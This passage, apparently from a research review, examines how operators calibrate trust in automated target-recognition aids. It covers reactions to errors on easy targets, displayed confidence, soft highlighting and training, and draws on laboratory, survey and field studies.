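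Defenders of calibration can reply that whether a marked object is a launcher does have a right answer, even if nobody knows it at the time. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems like this. A 2024 framework they discuss, by Ziyang Guo and others, defines good reliance with statistical decision theory, using known penalties for errors and a best possible score, much as signal detection models of cueing do. Jessica Hullman and others argue that experiments without a fully specified decision problem can describe what people do but cannot show that it is wrong. Benk and Sokol answer that this standard excludes the open-ended decisions that matter most. In target recognition, the two sides may be describing different stages of the work, since calibration suits identifying an object better than deciding what to do next.

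Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) keep calibration as a goal but reject reducing it to one number. In *CRiDiT*, they treat calibration as an engineering concern because too much trust and too little both create risks. They built a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal questions that estimates the user's trust and its own trustworthiness during a conversation, and treats a large gap between the two as a warning. In 144 recorded steps, they found that this gap was a poor criterion. The estimate of trustworthiness started from a general benchmark score instead of evidence about the task at hand, and higher stakes did not trigger warnings as intended. The researchers conclude that a system should compare the evidence itself instead of two summary scores.

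The equivalent question in target recognition would be whether operators doubt the marks that are likely to be wrong, such as those in terrain where the detector often fails. Experimenters can test this without trust ratings by comparing how often operators accept correct and false marks in each kind of terrain.

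## Loss of trust after errors on easy targets

Operators mostly notice a detector's errors on targets they can easily find themselves, such as a tank on an open road. These errors may also damage trust more than others, because an operator may conclude that software that cannot find a tank on a road is incompetent, even if it is right more often than the operator is.

### Easy and difficult errors in a detection task

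Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested this hypothesis in two experiments in which people looked for targets with an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets on easy trials for some participants and on difficult trials for others. Those whose aid missed targets on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on difficult trials. Müller (2025) reports in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* that people also tend to underestimate a detector's reliability after such errors.

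An aid that misses targets only on easy trials misses none on difficult ones, where people need the most help. But after seeing this aid miss easy targets, participants also rejected its advice on difficult trials. Their response criterion (c) fell, meaning they were more willing to report a target, and they performed worse overall than people whose aid erred only on difficult trials. The lower criterion makes sense if they no longer believed the aid when it reported no target.

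In the second experiment, the aid erred either on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult trials, and its errors were either misses or false alarms. Errors on easy trials again led people to distrust the aid and disagree with it on difficult trials. Misses and false alarms had similar effects, whereas false alarms did more harm in the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues.

The visibility of errors alone could produce much of this pattern. People whose aid failed only on difficult trials may have noticed few of its errors and so overrated it. Difficulty can also make people more dependent on an aid. *Transparent systems, opaque results* points out that people who find a task hard may accept an aid's answers even when they would do better alone. An experimenter who wants to show that people judge an aid more harshly for easy errors than for difficult ones has to make sure that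 they see both.

*Learning From the Slips of Others* offers a possible mechanism: an error stands out more when the task is easy because it conflicts with what the observer expects. In that study, one measure of the brain's response to observed errors rose with people's trust in the automated agent. This fits the idea that errors from a trusted aid are more surprising, but it does not show that errors on easy tasks reduce trust more than errors on difficult ones.

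### The expectation that machines do not err

How surprising an error is depends on what the operator expected. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, measured these expectations in an experiment with 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post. About half of the photographs contained a camouflaged soldier. Before starting, participants, who had all been told that their adviser was not perfect, estimated how many errors it would make. Those who would get advice from a computer program predicted 14 errors on average (93% correct), while those who would see a previous participant's answers predicted 46 (77% correct).

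Dzindolet and colleagues call this high expectation of a machine's performance a "bias toward automation". It differs from automation bias, which is a way of using a machine's advice. They also cite a 1973 study that found negative expectations.

Other papers, including *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, use the term "perfect automation" schema for the expectation that a machine will perform flawlessly. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* reports that when expectations are high, trust falls more steeply after a machine's error than after a person's.

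But trust in a machine could fall more steeply because it started higher, without any special attitude to machines. Suppose that trust starts at 93 for the program and 77 for the human adviser, and that one error removes 30% of either, as in the earlier example of the delta rule. Trust in the program drops by 28 points and trust in the person by 23, which leaves the program ahead at 65 to 54. Stronger evidence for the schema would be that people end up trusting a machine less than a person with the same record.

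*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes research on "algorithm aversion" in which people stopped using simple algorithms after seeing even minor mistakes, and penalised them more than they penalised human advisers. It also cites studies in which people preferred an algorithm to human judgement, so a person's attitude probably depends on the task as well as on the adviser.

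Asking people to predict how many errors a machine will make measures how well they expect it to perform, but not whether they will treat one error as proof that the whole machine is faulty. Two operators might both expect 14 errors in 200 images, yet when the software fails to mark a tank, one might keep using it while the other switches it off.

### Choosing between oneself and the aid

Dzindolet and colleagues also describe what people did after working with the program. Participants saw each Fort Sill photograph for about three-quarters of a second. They said whether it contained a soldier and how confident they were, then saw the answer from the program, which the researchers called a contrast detector. After 200 photographs, they chose whether to be rewarded for their own answers or the detector's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials.

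Most participants chose their own answers over the detector's, including 81% of those who learned at the end that it had performed far better than they had. In a related experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

The detector's errors on easy targets could explain this result. When a soldier was clearly visible, participants could tell immediately that an answer of "absent" was wrong. But they could not recognise a correct detection if they had not seen the soldier themselves, and might have taken it for a false alarm. The researchers did not vary how easy the detector's errors were to notice, so the experiment does not test this explanation.

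Participants also had reasons other than trust for choosing themselves over the detector. In one experiment, only 23% said they did so because they trusted the detector less than themselves. Some thought that a reward should depend on their own work, a reason given by 17% of those with an automated aid and 44% of those with a human adviser. Choosing themselves also cost little. Someone who was right 80% of the time and turned down a detector that was right 90% of the time would lose, on average, one correct answer in ten, or 50 cents.

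Dzindolet and colleagues propose that people compare the aid's perceived reliability with their own, which they tend to overestimate. An obvious error by the aid could lower the operator's opinion of it and remind them of a case where they did better. In this account, operators will not use an improved detector more until they believe it is better than they are.

In another experiment, the detector gave its answer before participants gave theirs, and was correct 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Dzindolet and colleagues measured error as one minus the area under each participant's ROC curve. This error averaged 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, and the detector's reliability did not change this pattern. The researchers concluded that people relied on the detector too much when they saw its answer first, and too little when they saw it afterwards.

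The first half of that conclusion does not follow. Anyone who gives useful advice any weight will make more errors when the advice is wrong. On the same measure, a person with a sensitivity (d') of 1.5 who made the best possible use of a 75% reliable detector would score 0.49 when the detector was wrong and 0.02 when it was right, if their errors were independent. The gap between the participants' two scores was much smaller, which suggests that they may have given the detector too little weight even when they saw its answer first. The two experiments also involved different decisions. In one, people judged a single photograph while seeing the detector's answer, and in the other they chose whose answers would earn their reward.

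*The role of trust in automation reliance* reports three studies by the same group with the Fort Sill photographs. Students at first considered the detector trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable version. When the researchers explained why the detector might err, students trusted and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

An explanation can make a baffling error seem understandable without showing how often it will happen. A detector that mistakes tree stumps for soldiers might do so in one photograph in 50 or in one in three. The same explanation would apply to both detectors, but the operator should treat them very differently.

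### When partial distrust is correct

An operator who distrusts a detector after easy errors may be right about easy images and wrong about hard ones. Suppose that an operator correctly judges whether a target is present in 95% of easy images and 55% of hard ones, while the aid is right in 80% of each. If the two kinds of image are equally common, these are the results of three ways of working:

| | Easy images | Hard images | All images |
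|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Follow the aid on every image | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Follow the aid only on hard images | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |

The aid is better than the operator overall, but the operator would have trouble seeing this. In 100 easy images, the aid makes 20 errors. If the operator's errors are independent of the aid's, the operator gets 19 of those 20 images right and can see that the aid is wrong. The aid also makes 20 errors in 100 hard images, but there the operator is barely better than chance. The two disagree about 47 of the hard images. The aid is right about 36 of these and the operator about 11, but without feedback the operator cannot tell which are which.

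An operator who assumed that every disagreement was the aid's fault would count 23 errors in the easy images and 47 in the hard ones, and would put the aid's accuracy at only 65%. An operator who counted only the disagreements about easy images would put it at 88.5%, which is too high. Noticing only easy errors would therefore not make people underestimate this aid unless they also gave those errors extra weight or treated their own uncertain answers as correct.

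Operators lose little accuracy by ignoring the aid on easy images. According to the signal detection model, they would be correct about 95% of the time if they ignored it and 96% if they gave it exactly the right weight. On hard images, ignoring it would cut accuracy from 80% to 55%. If distrust spread to hard images, as it did in the experiments by Madhavan and colleagues, operators would lose the whole benefit of the aid.

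To follow the aid only on hard images, the operator has to know which images are hard. If the operator misjudges the difficulty of a fifth of the easy images and a fifth of the hard ones, overall accuracy falls from 87.5% to 83.5%, which is still better than following the aid on every image. The advantage disappears once the operator misjudges 37.5% of each group.

It is usually reasonable to doubt a human colleague on hard images after seeing them fail on easy ones, because people who miss obvious targets tend to miss camouflaged ones as well. An operator who has never learned the right answers to hard images may have no better evidence for judging an aid. But the operator's own accuracy drops by 40 points between easy and hard images. If the aid's accuracy dropped as much, from 80% to 40%, it would do worse than guessing. The aid would be worth following on hard images even if its accuracy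 dropped by 20 points, to 60%.

Real image classifiers have different strengths from people. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) reports that classifiers were more accurate than people on the full test set, but people were more accurate on the images where the classifiers had low confidence. People and classifiers also tended to make different mistakes.

This supports dividing the work between them, though perhaps not in the way the example does. Images on which a classifier has low confidence are not necessarily easy for people. Fog might reduce the accuracy of both, while an unusual camera angle might reduce only the software's. An operator who relied on the aid whenever an image looked hard would then sometimes rely on it when it was least accurate. Displaying the software's confidence might help, if that confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

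### Whether distrust spreads to the whole system

Müller tested how people react when they can see every error a system makes. In each of three experiments, 33 participants watched short image sequences of people near railway tracks. A simulated AI system had highlighted the people it detected. Participants saw the original images next to the highlighted ones and rated the system's performance from 0 to 100.

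In the first experiment, ratings averaged 95 when the system highlighted everyone, 66 when it missed someone who was relatively hard to see, and 54 when it missed someone in plain sight. The 12-point difference between the two kinds of miss supports the idea that people judge errors on easy targets more harshly, but missing even the harder target lowered ratings by 29 points, which is most of the total drop.

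How easy the person was to see may not explain all of the additional 12 points. People in plain sight tended to be closer to the train, so missing them was more dangerous. The system had also often detected them earlier in the sequence and then lost them, which may have seemed especially strange. When it missed a hard-to-see person, it usually just detected them late.

Danger had a larger effect than visibility. When the missed person was harder to see, ratings averaged 36 if the person was on the tracks close to the train and 82 if they were far away and off the tracks. Müller had told participants that the system could only detect people, not judge danger. An operator might similarly lose more trust in a detector that misses a nearby tank than in one that misses a distant truck, even if the two vehicles are equally visible.

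Obvious misses in some sequences did not seem to lower ratings of other sequences. In the second experiment, false alarms replaced the obvious misses, but sequences without errors again received an average rating of 95, and those with hard-to-see misses received 65, compared with 66 in the first. However, participants were rating what the system had just done, with the evidence in front of them. They did not have to decide whether to rely on it in the next sequence, so Müller's results do not show that their trust in the system was unaffected.

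Anthis and colleagues instead measured use of an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. They showed 577 US adults ten of the tool's attempts. It failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then saw a summary of the results and bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents each time it succeeded. Drawing diagrams is quite different from finding targets in an image, but participants could see the tool's errors and the researchers controlled how many there were.

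More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to reduce use more. The uncertainty is large enough that errors on easy diagrams could still lower bids about as much as two additional errors would.

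The average bids also cannot show whether people distrusted the tool only on tasks similar to those it had failed. If a participant saw the tool fail on all five simple diagrams and succeed on all five complex ones, and learned the pattern, they should bid almost nothing for simple diagrams and nearly 50 cents for complex ones. Someone who saw and learned the opposite pattern should do the reverse. Their average bids could be identical, although both had learned where the tool failed. Detecting this would require comparing bids for simple and complex diagrams separately.

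Easy errors may also have affected participants' views of AI in general. Before and after the task, participants answered general questions about how useful they found AI, and their answers became slightly more negative after easy errors than after hard ones. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, only people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. Operators who are new to a detector may therefore react more strongly to easy errors.

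Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people assume AI finds the same tasks difficult as humans do, and so treat its failures on tasks that humans find easy as strong evidence about its overall performance. In laboratory experiments, this distorted people's beliefs in predictable ways and could lead them to decide poorly whether to use AI. Anthis and colleagues also cite an experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues (2022) in which people considered a model less accurate if its errors were on tasks described as "easy" rather than "difficult" or "impossible".

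These studies suggest that errors on easy cases can lower people's opinion of a whole system, not just of its performance on similar cases. Participants' disagreement with the aid on difficult trials in the experiments by Madhavan and colleagues is still the clearest evidence that this also changes what people do in target detection. Müller's participants could judge each sequence separately when they had all the evidence, so distrust may spread mainly when people cannot check the system's answer.

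According to Dreyfuss and Raux, people also read too much into an AI system's successes on tasks humans find difficult. Some of Müller's participants praised the system for highlighting people they could not yet make out themselves. An operator who sees a detector find a well-hidden launcher may assume it will not miss a tank in the open. If the operator therefore stopped checking easy images, their errors with the aid in the worked example would rise from 5 per 100 to 20.

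## Remedies that have been tested

Operators who accept false cues need different help from operators who miss uncued targets. Better information about a cue might keep an operator from accepting a false one, but an operator who misses an uncued target may never have looked at it. Most experiments on remedies deal with false cues.

### Telling operators how reliable the aid is

Operators often misjudge an aid's reliability, so an obvious remedy is to tell them how reliable it is. This should bring their response criterion closer to the best value, and it takes no time during the search. The Israeli radar analysts knew what share of the marks was correct, and they became more cautious as that share fell. But all of them had this information, so their results cannot show what difference it made.

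Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested the effect of the information itself, using a simulated combat identification aid for infantry. In the real system, a device on the soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the person may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend without a working transponder. The researchers compared each participant's response criterion for shooting with the best criterion for the aid they were using. Bryant (2009) summarises the study in *Combat Identification (15au)*.

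Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability, but they trusted and relied on it appropriately when the researchers told them the true figure. Bryant does not give the size of this effect, so it is unclear how many wrong shots the information prevented. Knowing the figure is not always enough, since Bartlett and McCarley's participants knew how reliable their aid was and still gave it too little weight.

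In the infantry experiment, participants who thought the aid was more reliable also trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more. But their beliefs about reliability were not closely related to their reliance. Bryant infers that beliefs affect reliance through trust. This is plausible, because an indirect relationship of this kind would be weaker than either of the two correlations that produce it. If trust had a correlation of 0.5 with both belief and reliance, for example, the correlation between belief and reliance would be only 0.25. But the same pattern could appear if relying on the aid made people trust it.

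A designer also has to choose which figure to give. Suppose that 90% of friendly transponders work, and that a soldier meets 50 friends and 50 enemies. Five friends and all 50 enemies will fail to reply, so 91% of those who do not reply are enemies. If the soldier instead meets 80 friends and 20 enemies, the figure drops to 71%, although the equipment works just as well. A soldier with a sensitivity (d') of 1.5 who followed the formula for the best criterion would shoot 78% of the friends who do not reply in the first case and 44% in the second. These rates assume that shooting a friend is no worse than missing an enemy. They would be much lower if the two errors were weighted realistically, but the best criterion would still depend on the mix of friends and enemies.

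For uncued targets, the useful figure is the share of targets that the system leaves unmarked. Operators have more reason to keep searching if they are told that two targets in ten have no mark than if they are told that 80% of marks are correct. A warning of this kind may have helped participants in the gauge experiment catch the failures that their aid missed, but every group with an imperfect aid received one, so its separate effect is unknown.

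People may not adjust well if nobody tells them that a source of information has become less reliable. *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (Bryant and Smith, 2009) studied this without an automated aid. Thirty participants played an infantry soldier and decided whether to shoot figures that differed in uniform, rifle, direction of movement and whether they paused. In eight of the ten blocks, two of the ten friends or two of the ten enemies had one feature that normally belonged to the other side. Neither d' nor the share of friends shot changed significantly. Participants hit more than 80% of enemies in every block, but hit fewer when some enemies had a friendly uniform or rifle than in the final block, where all features were normal.

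Bryant and Smith conclude that participants became more ready to shoot when some enemies looked partly friendly, but their formula implies the opposite. They calculate the response criterion, c, in the usual way, so positive values indicate caution, but they interpret them as a tendency to shoot. Participants may have become more cautious, or they may have mistaken some of the disguised enemies for friends. The experiment did not test whether a warning would have helped.

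Dzindolet and colleagues found that explaining why an aid makes errors could raise trust in it even when the aid did not deserve that trust, so such explanations are no substitute for giving the aid's error rate.

### Showing confidence for each mark

A single reliability figure doesn't help operators decide which marks to doubt. Suppose 80 of 100 marks are correct, and the system can divide all 100 into two groups of 50, one in which each mark has a 95% chance of being correct and one in which each has a 65% chance. An operator with a d' of 1.5 who used the best criterion for each group would make about 13 errors instead of 15, and would accept about 9 false cues instead of 11. The gain would be larger if the system could better separate correct marks from incorrect ones.

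Entin, Entin and Serfaty (1996), whose work See and colleagues review, compared three kinds of supporting information. Participants searched distorted scenes containing seven to ten black silhouettes, about half of them targets. The aid put a square on each object it classified as a target, and participants could then request more information about it. Depending on the version, they saw the best-matching target type, the best match with a confidence rating, or the three best matches in order.

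All versions of the aid marked 90% of targets. They also marked 10% of non-targets in the accurate condition and 40% in the inaccurate one, so about 90% of marks were correct in the first condition and 69% in the second. Participants always did better with an aid than without one. Of the versions, the one that showed three ranked matches gave the best results when the aid was accurate and the worst when it was inaccurate. This may be because a list of three target types made it easier to mistake a non-target for one of them, and the inaccurate aid marked more non-targets.

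Most participants said they would prefer the best match with a confidence rating under high time pressure. Entin and Entin (1997) tested that version again and found that participants were more accurate with the aid than without it. They also had more hits and fewer false alarms when the aid was accurate than when it was not. But decisions took about 25% longer with either aid than without one. See and colleagues suggest that participants may have needed the extra time to request the supporting information. Displaying it automatically might save some of that time but add clutter. An unaided group that also spent 25% longer on each scene would have shown how much of the improvement came from looking for longer.

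How a display combines an aid's reliability with its identification of a target may also matter. Bryant describes a third experiment with the rifle-mounted aid, which compared showing reliability within the identification signal with showing it separately. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the two were combined. They also distinguished friends from enemies better when the reliability information was a graphic that degraded as reliability fell.

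Displaying higher confidence can make people more compliant, but this is an improvement only if the more confident advice is also more often correct. In Spain and Bliss (2009), *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, 41 people did a target detection task with an imperfect aid, which was presented as an expert or a novice with 25%, 50% or 75% confidence. People were more willing to comply with the highly confident expert aid, so both the "expert" label and the confidence level may affect compliance.

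### A threat estimate above the box

*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) tested a display that estimated whether a person was an enemy. US soldiers in virtual reality watched a figure in uniform walk towards them and judged from its camouflage pattern whether it was a friend or an enemy. They also watched nearby windows for a civilian. A box surrounded the figure in all three conditions, and in two of them a bar or a row of ten dots above the box showed the estimated threat, from certainly friendly to certainly hostile. The estimate changed continuously and became more accurate and less variable as the figure approached.

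The analysis covered 29 soldiers. Neither display clearly improved overall accuracy, but they may have changed how soldiers judged distant figures in the clearest uniforms. The table shows estimates from the researchers' statistical model of how often each kind of judgement was wrong for those uniforms.

| Starting distance and display | "Enemy" judgements that were wrong | "Friendly" judgements that were wrong |
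|---|---|---|
| 50 m, box only | 10% | 34% |
| 50 m, box and bar | 10% | 27% |
| 50 m, box and dots | 5% | 28% |
| 75 m, box only | 18% | 38% |
| 75 m, box and bar | 39% | 39% |
| 75 m, box and dots | 33% | 37% |

Soldiers shown only a box were wrong less often when they said "enemy" than when they said "friendly", which suggests they needed more evidence before shooting. For figures that started 75 metres away, this difference almost disappeared when soldiers were shown the bar or dots. Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the estimate more when they could not see the figure well.

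This would be a bad result for a commander, because "enemy" judgements were wrong about twice as often with the threat displays, while "friendly" judgements were no more accurate. Soldiers answered after an average of 3.3 seconds, and the estimate improved only as the figure came closer, so they may have followed it when it was least accurate. But the evidence is weak. For distant figures, the 95% interval for wrong "enemy" judgements runs from 6% to 34% with the box alone and from 20% to 47% with the dots. The interval printed for the bar does not contain the reported rate, probably because of a copying error. The researchers compared the two kinds of judgement within each display, which does not directly test whether the displays differed.

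The experiment also gave the displays an advantage that a real system would not have. Boxes sometimes appeared around civilians by mistake, but the bar and dots appeared only above the figure in uniform, so a soldier could recognise a false box by its lack of a threat estimate. A programming error prevented a fair comparison of response times, so the experiment cannot show how much the displays slowed responses.

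### Whether people use confidence well

Displayed confidence can mislead people if it does not match the system's accuracy. Engineers call a system calibrated if, for example, it is correct 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Neural networks are often overconfident, but engineers can correct this after training. Recent experiments outside target recognition have tested whether people use the corrected confidence, and whether they can learn to work with uncorrected confidence.

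In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed people a neural network's predictions about rain or loan repayment and asked them to rate how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity or approve a loan. Calibrating the network reduced the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from about 9 percentage points to less than 1 for rain, and from 6 to less than 1 for loans. Each version of the rain forecast was shown to 30 people, who judged 20 cases each.

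Calibration alone did not bring decisions closer to the predictions. Nizri and colleagues then adjusted the probabilities using prospect theory, which holds that people tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Under their formula and setting, people treat 90% as about 79%, and 10% as about 17%. The adjusted system therefore displayed more extreme figures than it had calculated. This significantly increased the correlation between decisions and predictions, but trust ratings were similar for every version.

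A higher correlation does not mean that people made better decisions. Exaggerating a target cue's confidence could be risky. If 80% of a group of marks are correct but the display shows 90%, an operator with a d' of 1.5 who takes the figure literally should accept 76% of the false cues instead of 57%. But exaggeration might offset people's tendency to give a reliable aid too little weight. Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and others in which people performed better when an AI system showed more confidence than was justified.

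Operators who get feedback might learn to correct for the exaggeration, which would remove its benefit. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people 50 chances to learn how an AI system's confidence related to its accuracy. Participants watched coloured dots for one second, saw which colour the system thought was more common and how confident it was, and judged whether it was correct. The screen then showed whether they were right. The two colours were in fact equally common, so the only useful information was the displayed confidence. The system was correct half the time for everyone, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each group:

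| Confidence display | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, with high confidence when wrong | 42% | 69% |

People at first accepted 62% of the overconfident system's wrong answers, but only 19% by the end. The best rule was to accept an answer only if the displayed confidence was above about 75%, instead of 50%. People learned this kind of shift as well as they learned to use the standard display. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn, and 44% of the people who saw it were still at or below 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials.

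Li and Steyvers explain the results with a model in which people learn how far to trust the system in general and how much its accuracy changes with its displayed confidence. On a log-odds scale, these are the height and slope of a straight line. Correcting for overconfidence mainly means lowering the line, while correcting for reversed confidence requires reversing its slope. The people who failed to learn the reversed pattern ended with a slope close to zero, so they largely ignored the confidence figure.

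A detector could produce a reversed pattern in one part of a scene, for example if it gave its highest confidence figures to a kind of decoy that closely imitates a tank. Operators would find this hard to learn even with immediate feedback, and in the field they may not find out for hours, or ever, whether a marked object was a target. Unlike participants in this experiment, they also have their own view of the object to combine with the confidence figure.

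### Why a confidence label cannot reveal an uncued target

A system can attach a low-confidence label only to something it has marked. In the earlier scene with 10 targets and 200 decoys, the system marked 8 targets and 20 decoys. With perfect labels, the operator could reject all 20 false cues, but two targets would still be unmarked. The aids in the experiments by Entin and colleagues also left 10% of targets unmarked, and participants could not request information about unmarked objects.

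Confidence labels might make unmarked targets harder to find. An operator who spends 25% longer on marked objects has less time for the rest of the scene. Better labels could also make the system seem more reliable, so the operator might search less outside the marks. To test this, researchers would have to report hits on marked and unmarked targets separately.

Labels could help indirectly if they allowed the system to mark more objects. Suppose the system keeps its 28 marks and adds faint ones for weaker candidates, using a threshold loose enough to mark 95% of all targets. According to the signal detection model, the faint marks would cover an average of 1.5 targets and 43 decoys. Only about 3% of the faint marks would be correct, but that is three times the share of targets among all the objects that were originally unmarked. Inspecting about 45 more objects to find one or two more targets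 might be worthwhile if the operator had time and missing a target was serious.

Gardony and colleagues cite research on medical images by Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe (2017) in which showing the software's degree of confidence reduced attentional tunneling. This could happen because weak marks hold attention less, or because graded marks cover some targets that a yes-or-no system would leave unmarked. Soldiers in the 2024 experiment saw the threat estimate only on figures that already had a box, so the experiment tested neither explanation.

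### Softer and less precise marks

If a bright box draws too much attention to one place, a subtler mark might leave more for the rest of the scene. Soft highlighting, for example, marks an area with a glow or blur instead of a hard outline. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, Gardony and colleagues (2022) note that people in experiments by Kneusel and Mozer (2017) searched still images better with soft highlights than with hard ones. Gardony and colleagues tested whether soft highlighting would also work in a moving scene.

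Forty US soldiers did an earlier version of the friend-or-enemy task with a yellow box, a yellow glow or no mark. The marks did not distinguish friends from enemies. They also appeared on three or four civilians at a time, so only about a quarter of the marks in view were correct. The civilians did not wear camouflage, so the false marks were probably easy to dismiss.

Neither kind of mark changed how often soldiers confused friends and enemies, or how quickly they first looked at the approaching figure. With the box, they let the figure come about 2.5 metres closer before deciding than with the glow or no mark, a small delay of probably about a second. Soldiers rated the task as more frustrating with the glow than with no mark (45 compared with 36 out of 100), and several reported eye discomfort. The researchers had made the glow grainy to imitate a real display with limited resolution,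 and the glow may have appeared to flicker as a result. A smoother glow might cause less discomfort.

The civilian who appeared in a window was a partial test of tunneling. Soldiers reported this person 87.5% of the time, and the type of mark made no overall difference. There was one sign that the glow did harm. Soldiers using it detected the civilian 81% of the time when the civilian appeared only while they were looking at the approaching figure, and 90% of the time when the civilian's appearance did not depend on where they were looking. The other displays showed no clear difference between the two conditions.

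Because the box caused no measurable tunneling, the experiment could not show whether a softer mark would reduce it. The civilian appeared in about 80% of trials, always in one of four windows, and moved slightly to attract attention. Soldiers often reported the civilian without looking directly at the window. In the experiments where participants missed more targets with cues, the uncued target was usually much rarer.

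The pace of the task had a larger effect than any of the marks. In the 2022 experiment, soldiers took an average of 15.7 seconds and misjudged about 7% of the clearest uniforms. In the faster 2024 version, which awarded points and sometimes ended a trial early, they misjudged 27%. The two versions differed in other ways, but the results suggest that giving operators more time could prevent more errors than changing the shape of the mark.

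Designers could also make a cue less precise, so that operators have to find the object for themselves. In the nuclear device experiment, the less precise cue saved about as much time as the more precise one but did not help people notice more uncued devices. Warden and colleagues tested a picture cue that led to fewer errors than the arrow when cues were wrong, but it made searches slower than having no cue. An arrow with a picture of the target beside it might be a better compromise, but Warden and colleagues did not test this.

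### Changing the order and extent of the search

An operator could search without marks before the software displays them. This would give the operator a chance to notice uncued targets before a mark drew their attention elsewhere, and to form their own opinion of objects that the software might wrongly mark. None of the location-cue experiments described so far compares an unaided first look with immediate cues.

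The closest evidence on an unaided first look comes from aids that judge a whole image. The timing of the aid's answer made little difference in the baggage screening experiment, and Dzindolet and colleagues compared early and late answers only across experiments that asked for different decisions. An early answer about a whole image does not draw attention away from part of it, so an unaided first look might help more with location cues.

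A longer first look would find more targets but take more time. In the earlier search example with 32 non-target objects, a first look of 3 seconds would cover nine objects, so it would reach a single uncued target about 27% of the time. It would also use more than half of the 5 seconds that a correct arrow saves. A complete unaided search would remove the cue's time advantage altogether.

Another option is to require operators to search outside the marks before they finish. This should help when people stop too soon, as De Maio and Becker's helicopter pilots did. De Maio and Becker did not test this, and it could have recovered at most about 1% of the targets in their experiment because the pilots missed so few. It might help much more where targets are harder to see or more widely scattered.

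Searching the whole area would also have taken the pilots longer. The extra time would be less dangerous for a crew reviewing images behind cover than for a soldier facing an approaching enemy.

Requiring operators to search an area guarantees only that the area appears in front of them. In the nuclear device experiment, people sometimes failed to notice targets that passed through the middle of their view. Software that recorded which areas an operator had viewed would have counted those places as searched.

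### Practice with an aid that fails

Training could teach operators what an aid's errors look like and where they tend to occur. *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification*, a research agenda, argues that soldiers need to learn to resist false expectations, especially under stress, as well as practise recognising vehicles and uniforms. It discusses possible approaches to such training.

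Expectations can affect decisions to shoot even without an aid. In an experiment Bryant describes, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village. When the instructions warned of a general threat, participants were more likely to report an enemy and slightly more likely to mistake a friend or civilian for one. A false cue could have a stronger effect on someone who already expects to find an enemy.

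None of the target-cueing experiments described so far compares operators who practised with an aid's failures with operators who did not. The dot experiment by Li and Steyvers comes closest to testing this kind of practice, and people improved greatly within 50 trials. But they got immediate feedback, and the system was wrong half the time, so they had many errors to learn from. If 95% of a detector's marks are correct, a trainee who sees 50 marks will see 2.5 false ones on average, and about one trainee in 13 will see none.

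An instructor could solve this by including more false cues, but trainees might then expect the same error rate in the field. Someone with a d' of 1.5 who has learned to treat half of all marks as false will reject 23% of correct cues. If 95% of the marks are correct, that person will make about 23 errors per 100 marks, compared with 5 for someone using the best criterion. Trainees would therefore need to learn the aid's normal error rate as well as what its errors look like. The choice of examples also matters. In experiments by Madhavan and colleagues, the aid's errors on easy targets made people reject good advice on difficult ones.

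Practice would have to include uncued targets to prepare people to find them. Nicoll's results suggest that repeated exposure to a rare uncued threat may teach people to keep looking for it, although he did not design his experiments to test training. In the nuclear device experiment, however, repeated exposure did not prevent the extra misses near cued tanks.

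## Evidence from surveys, field trials and systems in use

Laboratory experiments do not show how trained crews behave with real equipment when a mistake could kill someone. Field trials and accounts of operations come closer to those conditions, but they usually lack a known correct answer for each object, a comparison with the same crews working unaided, and a count of the targets that nobody found. The experiment with Israeli radar analysts had all three, so it is unusually informative about people who do this work.

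Misses of uncued targets are especially hard to study in the field. Suppose a system marks 10 objects and soldiers later confirm 8 as targets. The record would be the same whether the area held 10 targets or 40. Researchers can identify false cues from that record, but they can't identify misses unless someone also searches the unmarked ground.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Surveys lack real stakes but can reach far more people than laboratory experiments. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether each of ten pictured aircraft, with some features hidden, belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an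 AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

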